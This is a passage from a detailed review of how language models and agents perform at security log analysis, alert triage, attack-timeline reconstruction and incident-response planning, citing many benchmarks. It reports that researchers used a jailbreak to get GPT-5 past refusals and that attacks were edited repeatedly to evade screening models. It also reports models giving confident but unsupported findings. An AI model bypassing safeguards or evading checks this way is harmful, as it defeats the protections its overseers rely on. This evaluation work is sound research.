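Gemini 2.5 Flash again raised too many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised few alarms. On DARPA-E3 THEIA, Claude had a high precision of 0.86 but detected only six of the 64 malicious events. One correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation, but a reconstruction based on those six events would leave out most of the attack.

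Some recordings were much easier. On DARPA-E3 TRACE, none of the nine models raised a false alarm, and eight had an MCC of about 0.98. Conventional detectors also did worse on the noisier DARPA-E5 recordings than on E3. Orthrus's average precision fell from 0.66 to 0.43, and Velox's from 0.85 to 0.12. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the language models' results, because both detectors first learn a machine's normal behaviour from attack-free logs.

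Step 1 gives the models a considerable advantage because it uses the official account of when the attack took place, which a SOC wouldn't have. The DARPA recordings and their published solutions may also have been in the models' training data. Sun and colleagues looked for signs of memorised answers and found none, but a model could use memorised material without making that obvious.

### Voting and self-review

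Majority voting helped the less stable models. In the voting experiment, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did little better than guessing with one attempt but became competitive with three. Five or seven attempts added almost nothing, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already stable with one. Voting doesn't reliably help weak models, however. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two small models, and accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others. Voting can cancel errors that vary between attempts, but it won't correct a model that flags `clear_logs` as suspicious every time.

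Asking a model to review its own answer had mixed effects. GPT-5.2's MCC rose from 0.510 to 0.675 when it reviewed each attempt before the vote, but fell to 0.476 when it reviewed only the combined result. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with a single review after the vote, which raised its MCC from 0.428 to 0.553. Claude's MCC fell with either kind of review. In the alert-triage test by Tsegai and colleagues, self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. The model often reinterpreted evidence it already had instead of bringing in anything new.

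### More reasoning, and different answers each time

In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published a comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models covering 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The reasoning setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

Cisco Talos asked a model to decide whether 80,054 log records were real or synthetic. The records were synthetic, but the instructions said they might be real. Talos chose this task because it requires much the same techniques as an investigation but produces a single number, from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic). Four copies of the model formed a panel, each with a different role such as threat hunter or network forensics analyst, and searched the files with command-line tools. The panel's score was the average of their four scores, and Talos ran five panels for each setting.

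| Setting | Median score | Range over five panels | Cost per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | 96.25 | 95.00–98.00 | $55.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.75 | 92.00–95.75 | $38.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 90.00 | 88.75–92.75 | $53.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 87.25 | 70.25–89.50 | $28.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 73.00 | 57.25–77.50 | $5.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 58.25 | 46.00–74.00 | $0.39 |

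More reasoning mostly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, except for a dip at "max". Each increase in reasoning lowered the scores of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8 points from medium to high reasoning, then lost 9.5 at the next level.

Cisco Talos doesn't identify a cause, and the design of the test makes one hard to find. With only five panels, chance may explain some of the smaller differences. A bigger problem is that the test included no real dataset for comparison, so a model that called everything synthetic would have scored 100. Luna's falling scores could therefore mean that longer reasoning made its verdicts less certain, rather than made it worse at reading logs. Even so, the typical reviewer leaned towards the wrong answer, with median scores across all settings of 43 for threat hunters and 31 for detection engineers.

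Higher settings also produced more unusable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the required output format at low and medium, but broke it in 15 of 29 attempts at max. Cisco Talos left out Anthropic's Fable model because Anthropic's safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, even though the group's account had relaxed restrictions for security professionals.

The spread between panels can matter more than the median. GPT-5.6 Sol's median was only 2.75 points lower at "high" than at "max", but its worst panel scored 70.25 at "high" and 88.75 at "max". A SOC that runs a model once on each case gets one result from that range, and an unusually bad result may lead it to close a case that was a real attack. Each panel score is also an average of four reviewers, so single runs probably vary more than the table suggests.

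### Newer models and prepared evidence

The five models in AuditBench date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested two models that appeared in September and October 2026, Jev and Clef. Both are *decision models*, which read an input once and return a probability instead of text. They screen web requests and pass suspicious ones to a slower model or a person. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of ordinary harmless requests, both caught at least 97.6% of the attacks in each of seven families.

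The researchers then took requests that exploit known vulnerabilities and replaced the attack in each with a legitimate value. Jev still escalated 37% of these harmless requests. Their general form seems to have been enough to make them look suspicious, much as an ominous file name was in AuditBench.

Jev's answers also vary. By repeatedly editing attacks and checking the probability Jev gave, the researchers got 43% of them past it within 300 queries. When they resubmitted the successful versions, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers, so a single run would have made these evasions look far more reliable than they were. Clef gave the same answer each time, so the 26% of attacks that got past it did so every time. AuditBench, by Anand and colleagues, includes no attacks designed to fool a model, so it doesn't measure how easily an intruder could fool one.

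The SecLog-Bench test by Wang and colleagues gives the model records that belong to an attack, and the model has to judge how far the attack got by choosing preparation, execution, result, or "not enough evidence". For example, a web request containing a command to read the password file shows that somebody tried to run the command. An investigator needs a record of the program starting to conclude that the command ran, and a record of the file's contents being sent back to the requester to conclude that it worked.

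Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of eight models, getting 44% of 216 cases correct. GPT-5.4 got 33%, and random guessing would get 25%. Two human reviewers independently agreed on 92% of the answers, so the questions were reasonably clear. When the evidence was insufficient, every model still chose a definite stage at least half the time. Some correct answers also rested on claims that the logs did not support.

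GPT-5.4 did much better when Wang and colleagues linked related records. On a subset of 96 cases, it got 27% right from the full records, 29% from a shortened list, and 50% when the same shortened list showed which web request, program and network connection belonged together. A fixed test can isolate an effect like this because it keeps the evidence constant. But the team linked the records using extra markers that its software saved during the attacks. An investigator who arrives after a real break-in doesn't have these markers and must first find the records and work out which ones belong together.

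## Tests of agents that investigate and rebuild a timeline

In SecLog-Bench, the researchers chose the records each model judged. An investigating agent has to find the records itself and decide when to stop searching. In the best results so far, agents correctly answer about four in five questions about an intrusion. But they rarely get every question in a case right, and they do worse when they have to put the facts into a complete sequence.

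### How an agent works through a case

Most of these agents alternate between reasoning and acting, a design called ReAct. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, illustrate it with a port scan, in which somebody tries many of a machine's numbered connection points to find out what is running on it. The agent receives a recording of network traffic and has to determine whether anyone scanned the network, and from which address. It works in a loop:

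1. It forms a hypothesis, such as that one machine tried to connect to many ports on another.
2. It writes a command that would test this, here one that lists the connection attempts.
3. It reads the result. If the output is very long, a separate call to the model condenses it piece by piece.
4. It revises the hypothesis. The output shows 172.20.10.4 trying many ports on 172.20.10.5, which supports the idea of a scan.
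5. It pivots, which means taking an address, account or file from the result and searching for it elsewhere. A sensible next search would be for whatever else 172.20.10.4 did.
6. It stops when it has an answer, gives up or runs out of steps.

Pivoting is difficult because a relevant record may not contain any of the words in the query. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that deals with this by also fetching the entries just before and after each match, and records that mention the same machine, account, program or file.

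An agent can reach the right answer by a different route from the reference solution. In one case from Wu and colleagues' ExCyTIn-Bench, the reference solution finds a user's ID and uses it to look up the account's security identifier. GPT-4o also found the ID, but then went through two sets of email logs before arriving at the right identifier.

### SIABench: many right answers, few complete cases

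SIABench, the test that Jajodia and colleagues built, contains 25 investigations with 229 questions, taken from public training exercises for analysts. The team reworded questions that gave too much away. Instead of asking for the address behind the port scan, for example, they ask whether there was a scan and, if so, where it came from. These are the average shares of questions that the models answered correctly in each investigation:

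| Evidence | Investigations | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Median of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network recordings | 8 | 88% | 88% | 48% |
| Memory and disk images | 7 | 79% | 76% | 29% |
| Malicious files and code | 6 | 74% | 76% | 40% |
| Log files, phishing emails and kits | 4 | 84% | 80% | 57% |
| All | 25 | 82% | 81% | 42% |
| Investigations with every answer right | | 8 | 5 | 1 |

An investigation has about nine questions, so an agent that answers 82% of them correctly will still usually make at least one mistake per case. The mistakes were concentrated in the hard cases. On the hardest memory investigation, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered a third of the 15 questions correctly and GPT-5 about a quarter. Both models were better at spotting scans than at working out how the attacker got in, a task on which they scored about 71% and 67%.

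For the two best models, the most common cause of failure was *question dependency*, in which an early miss makes later answers wrong. If the agent fails to extract a malicious PDF from a network recording, it can't answer questions about what the PDF did. Weaker models sometimes identified the address that had sent the most packets as the scanner, without checking for the pattern of a scan. Any later search based on that address would investigate the wrong machine.

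Some of these exercises have published solutions, which the models may have seen in training. The team therefore also tested GPT-5 on four exercises published after its training data ended, and it got 17 of 20 questions right. Memorisation can't explain all of its success, but these exercises were probably easy, since the older GPT-4o got 15 right. A security team also can't depend on an agent that may refuse to examine malware during an incident, and GPT-5 initially refused some of the main test's tasks as policy violations. The researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) to make it complete them.

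### ExCyTIn-Bench: credit for part of the path

ExCyTIn-Bench contains 57 log tables from a fictional company on which Wu and colleagues carried out eight multi-stage attacks. To write the questions, they built a graph that links each alert to the accounts, addresses and files it mentions. For each question, they picked two alerts, gave the agent the details of one, and asked for something connected to the other. The shortest path between the two alerts is a reference solution, but the agent can take another route.

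A correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the answer is wrong but contains findings from along the reference path, the agent earns

$$r=\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}0.4^{\,j}\,x_{n-j}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps in the reference solution and $x_i$ is 1 if the agent's answer includes the finding from step $i$, and 0 otherwise. The last finding before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and so on. An average reward of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the agent answered 60% of the questions correctly, because some of that reward may be partial credit.

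The test set has 589 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 was the newest of the 19 models and had the highest average:

| Attack | Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Median of 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 57 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Fileless attack | 11 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Malicious document with a backdoor | 82 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Theft of domain credentials | 56 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
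| Ransomware | 98 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Financial manipulation in SAP | 87 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Phishing and theft of a sign-in key | 100 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Human-operated intrusion | 98 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| All | 589 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Both leading models date from late 2025, so current models may well do better. Models whose queries ran successfully more often also tended to earn higher rewards (a correlation of 0.86), which suggests that the test partly measures how well a model handles an unfamiliar database.

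Agents also relied heavily on alerts from earlier detectors. GPT-4o's average reward was 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, 0.213 with raw logs alone, and 0.459 with alerts alone. The alerts-only score is high partly because the questions come from the alert tables. An attack that sets off no detector leaves an investigator with only the raw logs, so the raw-log score is the best guide of the three to how GPT-4o would do against a stealthy intruder. Searching all 44 days of logs instead of just the period of the attack lowered the reward only slightly, to 0.248, but many of the questions mention a time, which narrows the search.

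Allowing GPT-4o up to three attempts raised its reward from 0.354 to 0.563. However, the software decided whether another attempt was necessary by using the answer key, which a SOC does not have.

### Searches that find nothing

An agent's searches often return no records, and its conclusion about the incident can depend on how it interprets that. Suppose an agent investigating the 02:19 login searches the web server's log for 203.0.113.44 between 02:15 and 02:25. It finds nothing, because the visitor had requested the settings file earlier, at 02:11. The empty result rules out a request in those ten minutes, but an agent could easily take it to mean that the address never contacted the web server.

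Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often make this kind of mistake. Their test, ALERT-BENCH, gives an agent one alert and access to a working SIEM, and the agent must close the alert or escalate it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack. A ReAct agent using GPT-4.1 closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did.

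The simplest of the five approaches compared, which made at most three searches, had the highest F1, at 0.744. The most elaborate used more than six times as many tokens and scored 0.371. Four of the five gathered fewer successful search results before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing an alert ends the investigation.

The team then built AIDA, which divides the job among three roles. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. The second challenges that verdict after reading the evidence but not the first role's reasoning. The third, a judge, makes the final decision and needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

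There are two reasons to doubt that the debate caused most of the improvement. Two detection rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed fewer attacks than AIDA and raised no false alarms. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first role alone had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the first role's better instructions, which the team had adjusted using other alerts from the same recording.

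AIDA also did well on a second recording, where it missed one of about 20 attack alerts. For the missed alert, the first role searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long series of probes, so the search returned only the original alert. The other two roles relied on the same inadequate search and agreed to close the alert.

Triage looks much easier in SIABench than in ALERT-BENCH. GPT-5 correctly identified 52 of 55 real attacks and all 80 false alarms, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 127 of the 135 right. But Jajodia and colleagues gave the agent the relevant stretch of network traffic with each alert, whereas ALERT-BENCH agents had to find their own evidence. The tests also used different models and attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with the search being the hardest part.

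### What a structured investigation added

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, compared a model's verdict with and without an investigation. They used two half-hour logs from a web server in the AIT collection, one recorded during an attack and one during ordinary activity, and an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour".

In the simple version, the model received this alert and a summary of the network alerts, with their number, the most common types and the busiest addresses. The structured version added four steps:

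1. One call to the model chooses up to four prepared database queries. It can write one more, and it must choose keywords for a text search of the login and system logs.
2. Ordinary software checks the queries, limits their time range and the number of rows they return, and runs them.
3. Another call summarises the results.
4. A final call reads the summary and returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or sends the case back for one more round.

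The researchers ran each model 100 times on each stretch. The table gives the number of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts, in that order:

| Model | Attack, summary only | Attack, structured | Harmless, structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
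| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

None of the models flagged the attack from the summary, but about two thirds of their verdicts were "uncertain" rather than "benign". The paper's text describes them all as benign, which its table contradicts. "Uncertain" was a reasonable verdict, because the clearest evidence was 286 failed logins to one account, and the summary didn't include login records. The structured version could search logs that the simple version never received, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a planned investigation from the benefit of better evidence. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model and incorrectly describes the data as the same in both versions.

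The models were also prompted to look for repeated login failures, and the test included only one attack. An average of 93% correct over 400 runs is good evidence that these four models can recognise this attack consistently, but it doesn't indicate how many others they would recognise. GPT-5-mini erred on the side of caution. It caught the attack every time but never cleared the harmless activity, so an analyst would have had to check every case.

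### From facts to a sequence

Building a correct timeline takes more than collecting correct facts. The investigator has to find evidence of each step in the attack, work out which records belong to the same step, and put the steps in order. Explaining the attack also requires knowing which steps made later ones possible.

Cadet and colleagues tested facts and sequences separately. For the facts, they asked five questions about each of four malware infections, such as which machine was infected and which outside servers it had contacted. With seven retrieved summaries per question, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 found every reference answer, while GPT-5.2 found 85%. In one case, GPT-5.2 repeatedly gave the name of a Windows machine when the question asked for the user, and retrieving more summaries didn't correct this. In another case, the GPT models named the servers the malware contacted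 later but missed the address where the infection began.

For the sequences, the team used a training exercise in which attackers broke into a Windows network. Two analysts listed the attackers' steps from the logs as a reference timeline. The system, running the open model Llama 3.1, analysed three consecutive periods of five or six minutes. The researchers compared the set of steps it reported with the reference set.

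The system found 11 of 11 steps in the first period, 6 of 8 in the second and 5 of 7 in the third. It reported no false steps, so its precision was 100%, and its recall averaged 82% across the three periods. The scoring compared sets of steps and ignored their order, so a report that listed the first period's 11 steps backwards would also have scored 100%. The researchers had developed their search queries for these types of attack and checked them against known attack data, so recall would probably be lower for an unfamiliar technique.

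DiagChain does score order. Liu and colleagues took 23 sets of attack records and made three versions of each: a clean one with the core evidence, a noisy one with some harmless activity mixed in, and a raw one with a broader stretch of the original logs. The resulting 69 cases contain 849 attack steps. These are GPT-5.5's average scores on attacks with at least 16 steps, where 1 is perfect:

| | Clean | Noisy | Raw |
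|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence of each step | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Grouping records into steps | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Putting steps in order | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Across all 69 cases, the strongest of the six model configurations got 39.6% of the steps right at every stage. Smaller models often found the evidence but left it out of their answer. According to the researchers, larger models got further but struggled mainly with ordering.

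That last conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ordering scores, which are higher than the grouping scores. The ordering averages may be high because a timeline with a few misplaced steps can still have most of its steps in the right order. Grouping clearly gets worse than ordering does when harmless activity surrounds the attack. Ordinary software can easily sort records by time when they have reliable timestamps (not all of DiagChain's do), but it can't put an attack in order until somebody has decided which records belong to the attack.

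Agents can also fail to cite evidence they have found. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested eleven models on reconstructions of real intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers. On average, the agents gathered enough evidence to support 44.3% of the attacker actions that the logs could reveal. The records they cited supported only 25.0%, so a reader checking those records could confirm just over half of the actions the agents had evidence for.

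Causation is even harder to test, because an agent could put the four invented entries in perfect order and still be wrong about where the password came from. Sometimes the records contain the causal link. In the Windows exercise used by Cadet and colleagues, the attacker requested a digital certificate in the administrator's name, and the mismatch between the requester and the name on the certificate shows how the attacker obtained the administrator's access. *CyberClear* (2026) gives agents long logs and no hints about the attack, and tests whether they can work out how one stage led to the next. Current agents struggle to identify these causal links and to reconstruct the complete attack.

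### Do the tests resemble real security work?

*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, reviews four benchmarks and argues that none measures what matters to defenders, such as how quickly a team detects or contains an attack. It considers ExCyTIn-Bench the most realistic of the four but objects that it consists of separate questions. Analysts work through a queue of alerts, often with logs missing, and a large part of their skill is deciding what to ask.

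SentinelLABS also objects to using a single fictional company with clean logs and well-known attacks, and to having models write questions or grade answers. It argues that general progress in AI brings little direct improvement on security tasks.

Newer results weaken the last argument, for which SentinelLABS cites a best score of 0.368 on ExCyTIn-Bench. Microsoft (2025) reported 56.2% for GPT-5 in October, and Claude Opus 4.5 has since reached 0.606. Both are general-purpose models and were tested without extra security training.

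Although the test uses a single company, Wu and colleagues argue that it contains eight separate environments because each attack has its own time period, background activity and events. This is a fair point about the variety of attacks, but all eight share the same security products and table layouts. The results therefore don't show how an agent would cope with a company that uses several vendors' systems and has misconfigured some of them. APTInvestBench goes further by varying which logs are available across seven conditions.

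The objection to using models as graders applies to ExCyTIn-Bench, where GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, though the researchers checked its grading by hand. Tsegai and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each verdict with a fixed label, and Cadet and colleagues avoid it by matching addresses and names against a reference list.

The strongest part of the critique still holds, because even the reworded questions in SIABench tell an agent what to look for. A question about port scanning, for example, suggests a search that the agent might not have thought of. CyberClear and other tests without these clues address this, but they don't measure whether an agent's work helps a team contain an attack sooner. They count a wrong turn the same whether it takes up two minutes or two hours of an analyst's time.

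Microsoft has announced plans for benchmarks tailored to the threats in each customer's own systems. A SOC could try something similar with its closed cases by giving an agent the original alert and logs, withholding the analysts' notes, and comparing the agent's result with the team's final findings. This would test the agent on the organisation's own messy data, although the answer key would lack anything the analysts had missed.

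## Invented evidence and unsupported conclusions

An agent can find the right records and still draw conclusions that they don't support. Its account of the four invented log entries, which suggest a theft from `files01`, could go wrong in five ways:

| Error | Statement by the model | What the logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| An event that is not in the record | "At 02:26 the intruder deleted `/tmp/q3.tgz`." | No entry about a deletion |
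| A wrong value | "The login came from 203.0.113.144." | `from=203.0.113.44` |
| A causal link the record does not show | "The intruder got the password from `settings.bak`." | A request for the file, and a login about eight minutes later |
| A missing log read as proof that nothing happened | "The intruder did not touch the mail server." | Nothing, because the mail server doesn't send its logs to the SIEM |
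| Unjustified certainty | "The intruder definitely stole the third-quarter accounts." | The number of bytes sent, but not their contents |

The last three statements could all be true, but for an investigator's purposes they are still hallucinations because the evidence doesn't support them.

### What a citation check can catch

The simplest safeguard is to make the model cite a record for every statement and have ordinary software look the record up. The instructions for *Holmes* (2026), an agent that investigates denial-of-service attacks, require every piece of evidence to include a word-for-word quotation from the data. The lookup catches the invented deletion, which has no entry to quote, and the wrong address, which differs from the one in the login entry. It doesn't catch a time the model copied correctly from a machine whose clock was wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion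 detection handles time, lists an automated timeline method that assumes the examined system's clock is correct.

Software can check a causal link only if the log records it, for example by noting which program started another. Otherwise, a plausible chain of real connections can lead to the wrong cause. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) tested this on faults in cloud services, where a failure in one component spreads to others. The open model Llama 3.3, working as an agent, gave three possible explanations for each fault. On the harder of two systems, at least one explanation followed a path that existed in the system in 73% of cases, but at least one named both the right component and the right type of fault in only 1.7%.

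Software can partly check a claim that nothing happened. It can list which machines sent logs and for which hours, then reject, for example, a claim about a mail server that sent none. It can't easily determine whether an existing log would have recorded the event. This check is needed because the GPT-4.1 agent in ALERT-BENCH closed nearly all attack alerts when its searches returned nothing.

The certainty of a conclusion is the hardest part to check automatically. A program can flag the word "definitely", but even when every quotation is genuine, a person has to judge whether the evidence justifies that word.

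### Correct guesses

A model can also reach the right answer without evidence for it, and most tests would count this as a success. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models logs of AI agents that made payments at a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited `in-3` as its source. The models had to work out which record `in-3` referred to. The researchers withheld the table that links these labels to records, so the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

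In 28 of the 64 cases, the answer depended on the missing table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a definite answer in 26 of those 28 cases, and 22 of its guesses were correct. GPT-5.6 Luna gave a definite answer in 21, and 12 were correct. In 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so asking a second model would not have exposed the problem there.

With the table, Claude gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna in 21. Across all 64 cases, each model still got 15 wrong. A short program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes with or without the table, and it abstained exactly when it should have. The program can determine where an account number appeared and which record a label refers to, but not why the agent made the payment. Both models ran with their reasoning turned off, so they might do better with it on.

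### How often models make unsupported claims

Published rates differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026), LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, wrote incident reports from the output of an attack-detection system. With an ordinary prompt, 32% of its claims had no match in that output. DeepFaith organises the evidence into fixed fields, tells the model to stay within them, and regenerates any report in which fewer than 80% of the claims have a match. These steps cut unsupported claims to 8%. In a separate count of errors in 200 reports, invented events fell from 21.4% to 6.1% and timing errors from 25.8% to 11.2%.

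These figures need some caution because the score that triggers regeneration also measures the result, so part of the improvement is guaranteed by the design. Without regeneration, the rate was 14%. A claim counts as supported if it matches the detection system's conclusions, so a report that faithfully repeats the detector's mistake gets a perfect score. A fixed template that only copies the detector's output into set phrases still scored 28% unsupported claims, but only 5.2% invented events. This raises doubts about the measure.

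Error rates were lower when the model only had to extract items from a phone. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) used data from a public forensics competition. Of the 42 names, addresses and other items the model extracted, 2 were wrong, and so were 4 of the 72 links between items in the resulting graph. The researchers report that the model missed nothing, but they assumed this rather than measuring it.

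The prompt in that study includes an instruction to refine values by "correcting inconsistencies", which is risky when the values are evidence. In the printed example, the original record contains an email address beginning `heisenbergercarro`, but the refined version begins `heisenbergcarro`, with a confidence of 10 out of 10. This may be a misprint, but comparing refined values with the source would catch this kind of change.

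Some studies use the word "hallucination" for ordinary classification errors. *BEACON* (2025), which labels descriptions of cybercrime, reports a hallucination rate of 36% for a base model and 14% after further training. This rate is 1 minus precision, so it is a poor measure of how often the model invents evidence.

The closest test of unjustified certainty comes from accident investigation. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) removed evidence from some cases to see whether models would leave them open. When the small model Qwen3.5-9B received all the remaining evidence at once, it closed every case, including the eight it should have left open. Nautil-SFT, a model with extra training, correctly left cases open 58% of the time. But it closed only 63% of the cases it should have closed, so the training partly replaced one error with another.

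### A formal definition for response actions

In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, a paper for the NDSS 2026 security conference, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) define hallucination mathematically. Their definition concerns what a team should do next, not what an attacker did.

They describe recovery by six yes-or-no questions: has the team contained the attack, assessed its scope, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored its services? Recovery is complete when all six answers are yes. Let $J(s)$ be the expected number of further steps from state $s$, and $I$ the available information about the incident. A response action $a_t$ is hallucinated if it makes no difference to the expected recovery time:

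$$J(s_t)-\mathbb{E}\{J(s_{t+1})\mid a_t,s_t,I\}=0$$

Suppose the team expects to need six more steps after the theft from `files01`. Changing the password of `svc_backup` might reduce the number to five. Updating the office printers would leave it at six, so that action is hallucinated even though the printers exist and the update works.

Nobody knows the true $J$ during an incident, so the system has the model estimate it:

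1. A model that the team has trained on 68,000 incidents reads the logs, along with threat information from online sources, and proposes $N$ actions.
2. For each action, the model predicts the new state, chooses a next action, and continues until it predicts full recovery. It repeats this $M$ times and averages the number of steps.
3. The system picks the action with the shortest average, updates the predicted state and starts again.

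The guarantee has two parts. If at least one of the $N$ candidates is useful, the system will choose a useful one, provided that $M$ is large enough to average out chance and

$$\delta>2\eta\,\|J\|_\infty\left(\|\tilde J\|_\infty+1\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest improvement that any useful action brings. The longest true and predicted recovery times, $\|J\|_\infty$ and $\|\tilde J\|_\infty$, must be finite. The model's prediction error is at most $\eta$. This error is the total difference between the predicted and true probabilities for the next state, and it cannot exceed 2.

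This condition is strict. If every useful action saves at least one step and recovery never takes more than six, $\eta$ must be below 1/84, or about 0.012. If recovery can take up to 13 steps, $\eta$ must be below 0.003.

The second part covers the possibility that all $N$ candidates are useless. If each is useless with probability $h$, independently of the others, this happens with probability $h^N$. The team estimates $h$ by checking $L$ sample actions, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the estimate $\bar h$ is likely to fall below the true value:

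$$P(h\geq\bar h+\varepsilon)\leq e^{-2\varepsilon^2L}$$

The experiments used $L=30$, which gives a margin $\varepsilon$ of about 0.28 at 99% confidence. If 3 of the 30 actions were useless, $h$ could be as high as 0.38. With three candidates, the bound would fall to about 0.05.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because all the candidates come from one model reading the same logs. Suppose the model completely misunderstands one incident in ten and handles the rest well. Then $h$ is 0.1, and independence would imply that all three candidates are useless in one incident in 1,000, but they are actually all useless in one in ten. In the experiments, adding candidates reduced hallucinations roughly linearly, while the theoretical bound falls exponentially. Hammar and colleagues attribute this difference to using only three simulations per action, but shared errors could also be responsible.

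### Did the planning help?

The team tested the method on 25 incidents from four public datasets and five false alarms, scoring the plans against reference responses. An action with unnecessary steps counted as two steps. The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with $N=M=3$:

| System | Average recovery time (steps) | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.5 | 3.0% |
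| Without online threat information | 14.7 | 4.1% |
| Without planning | 20.9 | 7.8% |
| Without the extra training | 25.7 | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.2 | 3.3% |
| Full-size DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.3 | 4.2% |

Planning clearly helped, and so did the extra training. The method cut recovery time by 17% compared with Gemini 2.5, the best of the large models, but barely reduced failures. The models it was compared with date from 2025, so the results may differ with current ones.

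The paper also reports that 8.4% of the method's actions were ineffective, compared with 11% to 12% for the large models. But in every row of its results, this figure is about five less than the recovery time, which suggests it may be the number of ineffective actions rather than a percentage. If so, ineffective actions made up more than half of the average plan's measured length. The paper recommends that a person check the actions before anyone carries them out.

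### Abstaining when the candidates disagree

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, February 2026), a follow-up paper, widens the definition of hallucination to include actions that lengthen the expected recovery, such as shutting down a server unrelated to the attack. The original definition covered only actions with no effect.

The new system can also decline to act. It compares the predicted remaining times $T^i$ for the $N$ candidates with their average $\bar T$ and computes a consistency score:

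$$\lambda=\exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T^i-\bar T)^2\right)$$

With $\beta=1$, predictions of 5, 5 and 6 steps give a score of 0.80, while 3, 6 and 9 give 0.002. If the score is no higher than a threshold $\gamma$, the system abstains. It then gets feedback by trying the best candidate on a virtual copy of the network or asking an expert, adds the feedback to the prompt and generates new candidates. Its reported recovery times are up to 30% shorter than those of large general-purpose models.

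The team sets the threshold $\gamma$ using the scores of past candidate sets from which the system would have chosen a hallucinated action. If future sets of this kind come from the same distribution, the system is guaranteed to act on at most a chosen share of them. For a limit of 5%, the team needs at least 19 past sets, because with fewer the system always abstains.

Even so, more than 5% of the actions the system accepts can be hallucinated. Suppose half of all sets lead to a hallucinated action and 5% of those pass the threshold. If only 10% of the good sets pass, a third of the accepted actions are hallucinated. The score also compares only predicted times, so three bad actions with the same predicted time get a perfect consistency score.

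### Applying the definition to past events

Neither planning paper tests statements about what an attacker did, and the definition doesn't suit such statements well. A false statement can speed up recovery if, for example, a model invents a back door on `files01` and the team rebuilds the server, removing a real back door it had missed. A true statement, such as the exact minute when the packing program started, may not affect recovery, although it could matter in court.

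Yun and colleagues' standard suits past events better because the available records must justify the answer, and "insufficient evidence" can be a correct one. Abstention carries over more easily than the definition does. A model could write several accounts of the same intrusion and omit the details that differ, though the 11 shared guesses show that agreement is weak evidence. The threshold's guarantee is also less useful against an attacker who can plant misleading entries, because new cases may then no longer resemble the old ones.

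Investigators also have a better check than the model's own predictions: they can open `settings.bak` and see whether the password is in it.

### Validation in digital forensics

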